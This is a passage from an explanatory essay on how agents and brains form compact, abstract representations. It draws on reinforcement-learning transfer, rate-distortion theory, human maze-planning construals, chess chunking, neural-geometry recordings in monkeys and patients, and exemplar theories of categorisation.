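The savings also depend on keeping distinctions that later tasks need. In the simplest column grid in *Reward-predictive representations*, a three-by-three grid, the agent earns 1 point for moving from the middle column to the right one. An abstraction that only needs to support the best policy can merge all nine cells, because "right" is a best action everywhere. If the agent averages over the cells, moving right appears to earn a third of a point and the other moves nothing, so it still chooses correctly. But when another task rewards a different column, the agent with merged cells can't tell whether to go left or right, whereas an agent that keeps the three columns separate can.

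The successor representation transfers less well than the three columns when the task changes in this way. Its predictions of where the agent will go depend on the agent's policy and on how moves work, so the agent has to relearn them if either changes. The columns remain useful even if a barrier in the grid also moves, as long as the cells in each column still behave alike. *Reward-predictive representations* applies the same idea to a simulated guitar, where an agent learns new scales faster by reusing what it learned about the fretboard from an earlier one.

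Sometimes only part of what an agent has learned is useful in a new task. *Generalizing to generalize* describes three experiments in which people had to learn where the reward was in a maze and which actions moved them around. How well knowledge of the actions predicted the reward's location varied between versions of the task. People switched flexibly between reusing the two kinds of knowledge together and separately.

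An agent can reuse behaviour from one task in another only if its description of the situation fits both. A policy for opening one door doesn't help with another if it refers to the first door's colour and the exact shape of its key. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that action abstraction needs state abstraction for skills to transfer. Their agent describes a state by predicting outcomes, which are features of the surroundings that matter for reward but aren't specific to one task. A policy based on these descriptions can transfer perfectly between some tasks, but only where their abstract states overlap.

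To get around this limit, Vereecken and colleagues turn pieces of behaviour into options that refer only to the predicted outcomes. An agent can use such an option wherever the same predictions arise, even if the rest of the task is new. In their experiments, these options considerably sped up learning in tasks the agent had never seen. But the agent learned them from demonstrations, so it did not have to do the search that makes Du's tree so difficult. The experiments show that good skills reduce the experience an agent needs in later tasks, but they don't show that an agent could discover those skills by itself from little experience.

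## How much detail should an agent keep, and how much do people keep?

Merging states can reduce the memory, search and experience an agent needs, but it can also hide a difference that matters. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory founded by Claude Shannon, quantifies this tradeoff. It gives the fewest bits about the state that an agent can keep while holding its average loss below a set level.

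Suppose 1,000 hikers are lost in a forest. Each is east or west of a river and wears a red or blue jacket, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each hiker can either cross the bridge or stay on her side. The camp is in the east, so her best action depends only on which side of the river she is on. A lookout who can see everyone broadcasts a single message to the whole group.

A full description of every hiker takes 2,000 bits, two for each. Reporting only each hiker's bank takes 1,000, and nobody goes wrong. With no message, the hikers have to guess, and half of them go wrong. If the lookout can send only 500 bits, half a bit per hiker, he could instruct 500 hikers correctly and let the other 500 guess, and about 250 would go wrong. He can do better if he and the hikers agree beforehand on 2⁵⁰⁰ numbered lists, each with an instruction for every hiker. He then broadcasts the number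 of the list that best matches the correct instructions. If the lists are well chosen, the share of hikers who go wrong approaches 11 per cent as the group grows, and no scheme that uses half a bit per hiker can beat that.

For this problem, the minimum number of bits per hiker at an error rate D, up to one half, is R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) measures how uncertain an event of probability D is. That is one bit with no errors, half a bit at an error rate of 11 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent. The first errors allowed shorten the message the most. Raising the error rate from 0 to 1 per cent shortens it by 8 per cent, while raising it from 49 to 50 per cent shortens it by almost nothing.

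The general definition covers any kind of loss. The agent acts on an internal signal X, which depends on the state S, possibly with some randomness. The mutual information I(S; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. R(D) is the smallest I(S; X) that keeps the average loss at or below D.

This minimum is enough only if the agent keeps the right bits, so the lookout can't use any to record jacket colours. The theory also leaves out computation. Nobody could search 2⁵⁰⁰ lists for the closest one, so an agent with limited time may need more bits than the minimum.

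### Putting a price on information

Instead of limiting the number of bits, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, charge the agent for each one. Their agent maximises its average reward minus I(S; A)/β, where A is its action and β sets how cheap information is. The best behaviour satisfies

p(a | s) = p(a) exp(βU(s, a)) / Z(s),

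where U(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its habits and shifts towards the actions that pay best in the present state, and it shifts further when information is cheap. When β is 0, it behaves the same way in every state. As β grows without limit, it takes the best action in each. If a correct choice is worth 1 to each lost hiker and a bit costs about a third of that, the best policy uses half a bit and accepts the 11 per cent of errors.

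Genewein and colleagues' main example is a shop's program that recommends a product based on what a customer has bought. There are 13 possible purchases in four categories, such as computers and baking, and the categories form two broader groups. Each purchase has one ideal recommendation, such as a sleeve for a laptop, which earns 3 points. Recommending the bestseller of the right category earns 2.2 points, and recommending the bestseller of the right broad group earns 1.6. If all purchases are equally likely, the simplest policies compare as follows.

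| The program recommends | Bits about the purchase | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One bestseller to everyone | 0 | 0.86 |
| The bestseller of the broad group | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The bestseller of the category | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The ideal companion | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Of these four policies, the ideal companion is best when the penalty per bit is below about 0.47 points. The category is best between 0.47 and 0.60, and the broad group between 0.60 and 0.74. Above that, the program should ignore the purchase. When Genewein and colleagues computed the best behaviour without restricting it to these four policies, most of their solutions still matched one of the levels, and the behaviour changed sharply between levels as the penalty fell.

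The program didn't discover the categories, however. Its designers had included the category bestsellers among the possible actions and given them high rewards, so the price only determined which level was worth using.

A second example gives the agent an internal signal as well as an action. A predator meets animals of nine sizes, three small, three medium and three large. It can hunt the small and medium ones but has to flee from the large ones. Different small animals require different hunting methods, while one method works for all the medium ones. If the predator can perceive only about two bits of information, the best signal distinguishes the small animals from one another but labels the others only as "medium" or "large". An ordinary noisy sensor with the same two bits blurs all sizes equally and brings less reward. When the predator is heavily penalized for using information to choose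 its action, separate methods for small and medium animals are no longer worthwhile, and the best signal distinguishes only prey from predators.

This second model bears more directly on whether agents need abstractions, because I(S; A) in the first depends only on behaviour. The hiker's table with eight million rows stores every state separately, yet it has the same I(S; A) as a short program that makes the same choices. In the predator's case, the signal itself is the same for several sizes.

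Both results also assume that the agent is penalized for each bit of information. Such an agent does best to treat many states alike, but it would not have this reason to do so without the penalty. The usual method of finding the best behaviour also evaluates every action in every state repeatedly. An agent with too little computing power to pick the best action directly could hardly do this, so something else, such as evolution or long practice, would have to supply the encoding.

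### One encoding for several tasks

An encoding that is ideal for one task may leave out what another task needs. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues use rate-distortion theory to find out when a single limited encoding can serve two tasks. Their agent starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid. In each trial the reward is in one of two places, and the agent's detailed state includes which one. The agent has R bits for its abstract states, and Turner and colleagues calculate the encoding that lets it imitate the best policy most closely.

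Performance depends mostly on whether the same actions serve both goals. If the goals are in the top left and top right corners, moving up is useful for both, so an agent that can't tell them apart still makes progress. If they are at the middle of the top and bottom edges, the agent has to know which one is active. One bit is almost enough for perfect behaviour in that case, but performance collapses below one bit because no useful grouping remains. With very little capacity, the agent does worse on these opposite edges than on the adjacent corners, even though the corners take more bits to solve perfectly. Goals in opposite corners take the most bits, and the agent's path to them increasingly resembles a random walk as capacity falls.

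Turner and colleagues expected that an agent with limited capacity might specialise in one task and give up the other. It specialised only when one goal was easier to reach or appeared more often. When the goals were equally attractive, it moved towards each with equal probability. Their measure of error encourages this, because it becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the best policy takes. An agent that cared only about reward on its first move would lose nothing by always choosing the same side.

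They also prove that the agent loses at most √(D/2)/(1 − γ)² in value, where D is the remaining error in imitating the best policy. With γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can be worth more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below 0.02. If the best policy always takes a single action, the agent must take that action about 98 per cent of the time to get D that low.

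Tasks conflict only if capacity is scarce and the agent can't reassign it. An agent that builds a new representation for each task, as Konidaris recommends, can use all its capacity for the current task. Experiments on planning suggest that people do something like this.

### What people leave out of a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) studied what people represent when they plan by having volunteers steer a dot through mazes on a screen. Every maze was an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles and the same cross of walls in the middle. The obstacles, start and goal changed from maze to maze. After each maze, participants rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle.

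Ho and colleagues call a simplified version of a task a construal. Here it is a set of obstacles that the planner takes into account, while ignoring the rest. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step costs one point, and so does each obstacle the planner represents. Leaving out an obstacle that blocks the route is expensive, because the plan may run into it again and again. Leaving out one in a far corner costs nothing and saves a point.

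Seven obstacles allow 128 construals. The model computes the value of each and assumes that people pick one at random, with higher-value construals more likely to be picked. A construal worth one point more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

In the first experiment, with 161 participants and 12 mazes, the model predicted fairly well which of the 84 obstacles people noticed. Ho and colleagues split the obstacles by whether the model predicted people would include them, and again by whether average awareness of them was high or low. The association between the two splits had an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally considered large. When the model's prediction was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was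 0.115 among 162 people who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles vanished at their first step.

To test whether these results reflected planning or just people's tendency to notice what is close to their path, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but were far from the best path. Half of the 156 participants had to say which of two places an obstacle had occupied. Their odds of answering correctly nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction. Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One had looked at the mazes for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task, and the other had followed a trail along a planner's route. The model still helped explain the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues adjusted for the control groups' answers.

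Another 346 people saw the obstacles only when they moved the mouse over them. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction roughly doubled the odds that they would uncover an obstacle. This evidence is more direct because the experiment recorded what people looked at while planning instead of what they remembered afterwards.

Ho and colleagues also compared their construal model with ten other predictors. Two came from search algorithms that represent the whole maze but examine some parts more than others. Two used the successor representation. The rest were simpler, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the path. Adding the construal model improved the predictions even when all ten were included, but closeness to the path mattered more in the first two experiments. In the combined analysis of the first experiment, removing closeness to the path worsened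 the fit by 1,080 points on a standard measure, compared with 499 for removing the construal model. In the mazes designed to separate the two, the construal model mattered far more. Removing it worsened the fit for correct recall by 112 points, compared with 6 for removing closeness to the path.

These experiments show that people plan with less than the whole scene in mind, even when they can see all of it. But every construal keeps the maze's 121 squares and the planner's possible positions and moves, so it is compact only in the number of obstacles it contains. It is an abstraction in the sense that two mazes that differ only in an ignored obstacle become the same problem, so ignoring details of a task groups tasks together.

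### How people could find a good simplification

The construal model is awkward as an account of thinking because finding the best construal takes more work than planning once with every obstacle. The model makes a plan for each of the 128 construals and tests each plan in the full maze. Ho and colleagues say the model describes the result people achieve, not the procedure they follow.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that takes less computation. The planner at first represents only the start, the goal and the central cross, and plans a route as if nothing else were there. It then imagines following the route, checking each step against the picture. If a step runs into an obstacle, the planner adds that obstacle to its representation and plans again. It also gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't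 used for a while.

When people had to recall obstacles, this procedure fitted Ho and colleagues' data slightly better than the construal model did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.93. It was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people would uncover, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the construal model.

The two accounts make different predictions about objects that affect the course of events but not the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict where a ball would land after falling past a set of obstacles. Sometimes the ball was sure to hit an obstacle but would have landed in the same section of the floor without it. The construal model leaves out such an obstacle because it makes no difference to the answer, while the just-in-time model includes it because the imagined ball hits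 it. Other obstacles made a large difference to the answer, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. Their memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and −0.65 with the construal model's.

So people's simplifications seem to be a by-product of imagining one course of events, rather than the result of representing only what is worth the effort. This is close to the explanation that Ho and colleagues tried to rule out with their two search algorithms, except that those algorithms started with a representation of the whole maze. In Chen and colleagues' account, people still plan with a simplified version of the scene, but they don't have to choose in advance what to leave out.

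Chen and colleagues also compared these methods in 40 randomly generated mazes, penalising each method for the computing it did and the obstacles it held in mind. The just-in-time method did best under most assumptions about the size of the two penalties. The construal model did best only when there was no penalty for computing and a small one for holding obstacles in mind. When the penalty was large for computing and small for memory, the best method was to include every obstacle from the start, probably because the planner then never has to revise its route. A computer with plenty of memory could easily fit this last case, so this reason for simplifying may not apply to it. The tasks also favoured looking things up as needed, because the scene stayed still and visible during planning and objects affected only what came near them.

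Attention also shapes how people simplify a maze. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one in the laboratory with eye tracking. Someone who was aware of one obstacle was more likely to be aware of its nearest neighbours and less likely to be aware of the most distant ones, whether or not those obstacles mattered to the route. The construal model fitted all three sets of data better when the researchers averaged its prediction for each obstacle with those for obstacles up to three squares away, as if attention were a spotlight. People also came closer to the ideal construal when the obstacles that mattered were all on the left or all on the right.

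It is harder to show that the ideal construal makes people perform better. Participants in the laboratory solved 95 per cent of the mazes within 20 seconds and with little detour, so they had little room to improve. They were actually faster in trials where their awareness matched the construal model less closely. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other features of the mazes, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both speed and awareness.

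*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) comes closer to showing a benefit. In its experiment, 70 people learned how the properties of flasks affected one another, and chose how finely to observe them at each step. They chose the medium level for 43 per cent of their decisions, the fine level for 38 per cent and the coarse level for 19 per cent. The study's model also preferred the medium level, which was detailed enough for the goals but picked up less noise than the fine one. People who used the medium level more often reached more goals and needed fewer steps when they moved to new problems. This is only a correlation, and better learners may simply have been better at choosing the level. The study also suggests a reason for dropping detail that is unrelated to memory, which is that the finest observations can mislead.

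A simplification that works for one problem can also hinder people on another. People often miss new uses for familiar objects, such as standing a candle on an empty box of drawing pins. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) attributes such rigidity to the effort of representing details and of switching between representations. Two online studies in which people could choose between kinds of simplification supported this. If switching takes a lot of effort, it can be reasonable to keep an old simplification for a problem that it fits less well. People therefore don't build the ideal construal afresh every time, and they are less flexible than the maze experiments alone suggest.

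The construal model can also help an observer interpret behaviour outside the laboratory. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies it to driving. A driver who wants to overtake needs to represent the traffic in the next lane as well as the car in front, because a plan that ignores that traffic could cause a crash. The paper assumes that drivers form such construals, so it isn't independent evidence that they do.

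### Chunks in chess

The mazes were new to every participant, but experts can also draw on years of practice. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did badly, and the master did no better than the others. His advantage with real positions evidently came from knowing which arrangements tend to occur in chess, not from a better memory in general.

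Chase and Simon concluded that players store familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it, and remember each group as a single unit, or chunk. Their evidence was that players put down several related pieces in quick succession and then paused, usually for more than two seconds, before starting on the next group. The study had only three players, but Fernand Gobet and Simon repeated it with more players and a computer display in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998). The timing and the relations between pieces closely matched the original results, although the masters' chunks were considerably larger. In a 1996 review of later experiments with random positions, Gobet and Simon also found that strong players do keep a small advantage there. This fits the theory, because even a random position contains a few familiar groups by chance.

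Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. If the number is 50,000, naming one takes about 16 bits. Specifying any four pieces on any four squares, without knowing which arrangements are common, takes about 34. Chunks therefore save short-term memory, but they require years of practice and a very large store of patterns. The representation is compact in what the player has to hold in mind during a game, though it may not be once everything the player has stored is counted.

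A chunk of this kind isn't clearly an abstraction either. If a master can put every piece of it back on its square, the chunk has lost no detail, and it resembles a compressed file more than the hiker's "west of the river". It also resembles a stored example, so defenders of memory-based accounts can claim the same evidence. Gobet and Simon later proposed that masters also have templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and open places that different pieces can fill. This theory supports the case for abstraction better, because one template represents many positions and the player adds the details that distinguish them.

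These experiments tested recall, so they are more direct evidence that experts use stored patterns than that the patterns improve their moves. Chase and Simon thought that a familiar pattern also brings good moves to mind, which would explain how masters can find a strong move after looking at few alternatives. But people need chunks to remember a position because human short-term memory is so limited. A chess program can easily store the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't need chunks for that. If it needs something like them, it must be because they help it judge positions it has never met.

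## Do brains form compact representations?

People plan routes through mazes as if some of the obstacles weren't there, but their choices don't show how their brains represent the simplified maze. A brain with a separate pattern of activity for every situation could produce the same choices, just as the hiker's table does. To find out which kind of code a brain uses, neuroscientists record many neurons and compare their activity across situations.

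### Reading a variable in untrained conditions

A neuron's firing rate is the number of electrical pulses it produces per second. The firing rates of three neurons in a given situation can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, and those of 500 neurons as a point in 500-dimensional space. A linear decoder is a program that multiplies each rate by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. This divides the space in two with a flat boundary.

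Suppose an animal works under one of two rules, and each trial either ends in a reward or doesn't, which gives four conditions. Even if each condition had its own random pattern of activity across many neurons, a decoder trained on all four could learn which two belong to rule 1. Successful decoding therefore shows that the neurons carry information about the rule, but not that the brain represents what the two conditions under each rule have in common.

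Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use a stricter test, which they call cross-condition generalisation. They train the decoder on some conditions and test it on the others. Suppose neuron 1 fires 5 times a second under rule 1 and 15 times under rule 2, while neuron 2 fires 5 times a second without a reward and 15 times with one. In rewarded trials, the two rules produce the firing rates (5, 15) and (15, 15), so the decoder learns to separate them at a rate of 10 for neuron 1. The same boundary correctly separates the rates in unrewarded trials, (5, 5) and (15, 5). If each condition instead produced a random firing pattern, a boundary learned from rewarded trials would classify unrewarded trials correctly only half the time on average.

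Bernardi and colleagues count a variable as abstract if the decoder does significantly better on this test than it would with randomly placed points. This kind of abstraction keeps a separate point for each of the four conditions. But the difference between the rules is the same with and without a reward, so whatever reads the code can ignore the reward.

### Monkeys and a hidden rule

Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey held down a button, saw one of four images, and then had to either release the button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a drink. For the other two, it only let the monkey avoid a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for every image without warning, and for two of the images, whether a correct response earned a drink also changed. Each set of rules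 was a context, and the monkeys had to work out from recent events which context they were in.

The monkeys usually got the first image wrong after a switch. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had evidently inferred that the other rules had changed too.

The researchers recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and 749 in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before each image appeared, all three areas held abstract representations of the context and of whether the previous trial had been rewarded. Only the two prefrontal areas represented the monkey's previous action abstractly, although an ordinary decoder could also identify that action from hippocampal activity.

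When the monkeys made mistakes, accuracy on the cross-condition test for context was about 11 percentage points lower in the hippocampus and 7 points lower in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell by 5 to 7 points, but the estimates of that fall were about three times as uncertain, and it wasn't statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish that mistakes affected cross-condition accuracy more than ordinary accuracy, which would have suggested that errors go with a less abstract code rather than with missing information.

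The monkeys had practised all of the test conditions many times, so the conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys could have inferred the rules from a large look-up table of trial sequences, without explicit knowledge of context. Their recordings show that an abstract code was present, but not that the monkeys needed it.

### Inference in human patients

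Hristos Courellis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2024. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes recordings from more than 3,000 neurons in 17 volunteers with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The volunteers learned by trial and error which of two buttons earned money for each image, such as a car or a piece of fruit. The researchers then switched the correct button for every image. After a few mistakes, volunteers could infer that the pairings they hadn't yet tried had switched too.

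When volunteers made this inference successfully, the activity patterns in the hippocampus had an orderly geometry that was missing when they failed. In a simplified picture, the patterns for each context lie on a plane, and the two planes become parallel as people learn. If matching images also occupy matching positions on the two planes, switching contexts shifts every image's pattern by the same amount in the same direction, so a decoder trained on some images would work on the rest.

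The human recordings link the abstract code to inference more closely than the monkey recordings do, because the code appeared as people learned. The link is still a correlation. In people, the code appeared only in the hippocampus, not in the amygdala or the recorded frontal areas, whereas the monkeys also had it in the prefrontal cortex. This difference may be due to the monkeys' much longer training, the species, or the exact recording sites. Volunteers who learned the pairings from verbal instructions developed the same kind of structure, so people don't need trial and error to form it.

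Brain scans provide some evidence for a frontal code in people. The brain often responds less strongly to an object if it has just responded to something similar. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* uses this effect to study how people represent objects arranged in two networks. It reports that when an object from one network followed an object from the other, the response in the medial prefrontal cortex depended on how far apart their positions would be if the networks were laid over each other. This suggests that the region represents positions separately from the objects that occupy them.

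### What a compact code costs

A compact code can make some distinctions hard to read. In the example with two neurons, the four conditions form the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the two rules, or the rewarded trials from the unrewarded ones, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The monkeys' task requires separating opposite corners in this way. If one image means "release" in context 1 and "hold" in context 2, and another means the reverse, then "release" corresponds to two opposite corners.

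The limitation gets worse with more variables. The monkeys' task has eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If the brain represented the conditions as the corners of a cube, with one dimension each for context, reward and action, a linear decoder could perfectly separate only seven of those groupings. With seven dimensions and the points in general position, it could separate all 35.

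Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued in 2013 that the brain gets these extra dimensions from neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity. Such a neuron's response to a combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. For example, it might fire strongly for one image under one rule and hardly at all otherwise. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that these neurons raise the dimensionality of the population's code, and that the number of groupings a linear decoder can make grows exponentially with dimensionality. In Rigotti and colleagues' recordings from monkeys doing a memory task, dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys erred. So good performance can also accompany a high-dimensional code.

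Mixing may also help a population of unreliable neurons transmit information reliably, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. But researchers disagree about how much mixing there is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in both areas it compared.

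### How one code can have both properties

Adding a little mixing gives the square most of the advantages of both codes. Suppose a third neuron fires 12 times a second in rewarded trials under rule 1 and unrewarded trials under rule 2, and 8 times a second in the other two conditions. A decoder can now separate one pair of opposite corners from the other using this neuron alone.

The cross-condition test still works. A decoder that learns the rules from paid trials gives the third neuron some weight, because its rate also differs between the rules on those trials. This tilts the boundary the wrong way for unpaid trials, but not by enough to cause mistakes. The decoder would fail only if the third neuron's two rates differed by more than 10, the difference in neuron 1's rates between the two rules. If those rates differed by much less than the random variation in firing, a decoder could not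 reliably separate the opposite corners. Between these limits, the code is abstract and keeps the extra distinction.

The monkeys' codes seem to be of this kind. Before the image appeared, Bernardi and colleagues' decoders averaged between 70 and 75 per cent accuracy over the 35 groupings, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was lower for simulated neurons arranged as a perfect box with the same scores on the cross-condition test. The monkeys' codes were therefore compact only in a loose sense. They involved many neurons, and while a few large dimensions can account for most of the differences between conditions, smaller ones preserve many more distinctions.

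The balance also changed within each trial. After the image appeared, average accuracy over the 35 groupings rose to about 88 per cent. In one of the prefrontal areas, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context about 90 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the cross-condition test dropped to chance. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the area was combining the context with the image to choose an action, although they had data from too few neurons to test this.

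In a different task, the neural code became simpler within a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers in detail, including their order. The neurons then represented the decision in a few dimensions that didn't depend on the particular numbers, and the decision could be decoded for new number pairs.

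Bernardi and colleagues also found an abstract code in an artificial neural network that they trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. Only these two groupings became abstract, but a decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer. Training a system to report certain variables can therefore be enough to produce abstract codes, while the information needed for other tasks remains available.

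### Codes that become simpler with practice

Most of these recordings come from animals that already knew their task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded two monkeys starting with their first session on a new rule. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, but a blue diamond or a green square didn't. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often when no reward was coming.

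The recordings covered 376 neurons over 25 sessions. At first, the neurons responded to random mixtures of colour and shape, and a decoder could read the colour, the shape and whether the combination would bring a reward. By the last stage, colour and shape were harder to decode, as was the shape's width, which never affected the reward. Whether the combination would bring a reward was no harder to decode than before. The share of variation along the code's largest dimension rose from 47 to 58 per cent. When the researchers introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, the code changed again until old and new stimuli shared an axis.

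These results suggest that random mixing is useful early in learning because it keeps every possible rule readable while the animal doesn't know which one applies. A simpler code is enough once the animal knows the rule. Wójcik and colleagues found that artificial networks penalised for high activity also came to encode only the combination, so saving energy may be one reason for the change.

The final code shows that single neurons can mix variables without making the population's code high-dimensional. A neuron that responds only to the rewarded combinations of colour and shape mixes the two, but a population made up entirely of such neurons has a one-dimensional code.

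The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of neurons rather than following the same ones. Their monkeys also practised a single rule, whereas Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had to keep switching between two sets of rules. An animal whose task keeps changing may have more reason to preserve distinctions it doesn't currently need.

Two other studies from 2026 differ on how much the human brain mixes variables. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus and nearby regions of 16 patients. The patients read a question, such as "Bigger?", then compared two pictures. Of the neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to particular questions, but only 73 responded to both. Just 50 responded to specific combinations of picture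 and question. Decoders trained to identify the question from neural responses to some pictures also worked on responses to other pictures.

Bausch and colleagues conclude that these regions favour flexible generalisation over separate codes for each combination. But they used pictures they already knew would excite some of the neurons, which raised the number of picture neurons they found. They also set a strict threshold for counting a neuron as selective, so they may have missed many neurons that weakly encode combinations.

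By contrast, *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found mixed selectivity in the hippocampus when people used a joystick to chase prey in a virtual game. Neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and the direction of the player's gaze. The paper nevertheless argues that the geometry of the code supports generalisation. Together, the two studies suggest that a brain can make variables readable across conditions with either mostly separate neurons or mixed ones.

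### Changing what the brain values

Recordings alone can't show why a brain keeps some features and drops others. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a feature's expected value influences this selection. Thirty-three people, each in a brain scanner, learned which of two fruits various cartoon characters preferred. The characters differed in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction. Only two of these features mattered in each block of trials, and participants weren't told which. Ignoring the irrelevant feature reduced the number of combinations to learn from eight to four.

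Cortese and colleagues fitted a learning model of each kind to every block. The four-case model fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks, and more often later in the session. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks value, was more active when participants expected more reward and when they used the four-case strategy. It was also more closely coupled with the visual cortex when expected value was high, and participants with a larger increase in coupling learned faster.

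These correlations could arise because value signals help people find the right features, or because people who have already found them can expect more reward. To distinguish these possibilities, Cortese and colleagues brought back 22 of the participants for neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal that depends on it. Participants earned money for making a disc on a screen grow. They didn't know that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one particular feature of the characters.

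After two training sessions, the participants did 16 more blocks of the fruit task. The four-case model fitted better in 123 of 176 blocks (70 per cent) when the rewarded feature mattered to the rule, and in 90 of 176 (51 per cent) when it didn't. The experimenters had chosen which feature to reward, so the participants' earlier success with it can't easily explain the difference. General practice can't explain it either, because it should have helped in both kinds of block. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the scans are that attaching value to a feature affects which simplified representation people use.

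It is less clear how this happens. The training may have drawn attention to the rewarded feature, which would fit Cortese and colleagues' suggestion that value marks relevant information in the visual cortex. They acknowledge that fast learning and abstraction occur together in this task, so anything that speeds up learning when the feature matters could look like abstraction. The intervention changed the value of a feature, not the geometry of a code in the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex, so it doesn't test whether making that geometry more abstract would improve people's choices.

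People could also manage without the simplification. The eight-case model fitted better in slightly more than half of the original blocks, although people learned more slowly in those blocks. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* similarly notes that animals can reach the same level of performance by rote learning or by using the structure of a task. Its recordings from the prefrontal cortex reveal differences in strategy that success rates can hide. Eight cases are easy to memorise, so small laboratory tasks can't show whether a brain could memorise every case in a world as detailed as the hiker's forest.

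## Can stored examples replace abstractions?

A hiker can judge a new mushroom by recalling the most similar ones she has seen, without any general idea of what makes a mushroom poisonous. This strategy keeps the details that an abstraction drops, so she doesn't have to decide in advance which of them matter. Unlike her table with eight million rows, it also covers cases she has never seen. It therefore seriously challenges the claim that agents need compact representations.

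### Prototypes and exemplars

In 1968, the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots into categories. The patterns in each category were distortions of one prototype, which people didn't see during training. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reports that people in experiments of this kind classified the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised, and better than other new patterns. It also reports that, several days later, they had forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the prototype. Many psychologists concluded that people form a summary of each category as they learn, and that this summary outlasts their memories of individual patterns, a view known as prototype theory.

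Medin and Schaffer proposed that people store only examples, or exemplars, and compare new cases with them. In their theory, the similarity of two items is calculated by rating how well they match on each feature from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and multiplying the ratings. The probability of placing an item in a category is its total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples.

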